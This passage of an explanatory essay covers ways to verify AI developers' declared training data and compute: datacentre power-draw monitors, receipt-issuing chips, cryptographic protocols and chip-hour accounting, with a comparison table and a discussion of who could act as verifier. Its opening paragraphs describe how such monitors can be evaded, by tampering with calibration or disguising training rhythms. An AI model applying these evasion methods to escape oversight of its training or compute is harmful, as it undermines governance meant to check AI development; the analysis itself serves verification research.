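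The monitor can also fail without any warning. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work. An operator that can interfere with the calibration can therefore bias the monitor in its own favor.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a way to detect training from the power draw of a whole building instead of individual chips. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. In a simulated data centre, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. With the best disguise they found, 13% of runs went undetected for a whole day, but small-scale tests suggested that the disguise would require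 93% more compute. Some other workloads produce a similar rhythm, and the method doesn't measure how much computing took place.

Measuring total compute more exactly would probably require different chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording the operations and data that went into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model, though the designers acknowledge that this would need detailed tracking to avoid counting the same work twice.

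Until then, a verifier could compare a data centre's declared work with its total capacity and ask about the difference. The two sides would first have to agree on what to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The chips did the extra work because they recalculated some results to save memory, so the developer has not lied, but the gap is larger than the 30% error the EU allows.

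### How far the tests have got

| Method | Largest test so far | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | In routine use at NVIDIA | Who released the file, and that nobody has changed it |
| Choi and colleagues' protocol | 1 billion parameters, though mostly 124 million | The declared data accounts for most of the training |
| Liu and Sharma's running record | 2 billion parameters | Few or no updates used undeclared data |
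| Liang and colleagues' proof | 13 billion parameters, for part of the calculation | The committed model achieves the stated score |
| Current probe on a chip | One chip, training a model of 168 million parameters | The chip is doing only the kinds of work declared |
| Power meter on a building | Simulation | Whether the power draw has a rhythm like that of large-scale training |
| Chips that issue receipts | None | The total operations behind a model |

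DeepSeek-V3, which is already two years old, has 671 billion parameters, far more than any model in the training experiments. Nobody has publicly verified the training data or total compute of a leading model by any of these methods.

### Who would do the checking?

The 2023 protocol would be affordable for a model like V3. At DeepSeek's own price for chips, the cheap tests would cost about $72,000 and retraining 1% of the run another $56,000. For the largest models, the same tests could take more compute than the EU's threshold for a whole model. If a run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the tests would use 1.3% of that, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier would also need the same kind of chips as the developer, or something close enough to reproduce the developer's results.

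Secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle. The verifier sees the training data, the weights and the code, which are most of what an AI company owns. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that can keep all this secure, and suggest running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. Until the checks are run, the developer might hand over only hashes. Even so, a complete record of training data would be very useful to a copyright plaintiff, and few companies would create one voluntarily.

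The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand documents but is short of staff. An evaluator such as METR has experience with confidential material, but its access can depend heavily on the developer's consent, as Anthropic's right to veto METR's review shows. A cloud company would learn the least new information, because its billing records already show the chip-hours. But it is less independent than DP World was when it weighed Alembery's containers, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in developers that use their chips.

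Chip-hours are therefore a more realistic first thing to verify than training data. Shipping began with weight partly because terminals could measure it without opening the container, and a cloud company can likewise confirm chip-hours without seeing any data or model weights. Chip-hours also limit how much compute a run could have used. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, V3's 2.788 million hours allowed at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. But 8-bit arithmetic can double the speed, so the hours alone would not have proved that V3 was below the threshold. A run half as long would have been below it at either speed, whatever the developer declared about its model or tokens.

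The check works only if the verifier knows about all the chips. A developer could rent chips from two companies and declare only one, or use its own machines, though a power meter might pick up a rhythm there that suggests training. An accurate count of chip-hours also doesn't show whether the developer trained on pirated books, just as Daewoo could not have learned from a correct weight whether its containers held plastic or concrete. And someone has to compare the verified figure with the declared one, which nobody at Maersk did.
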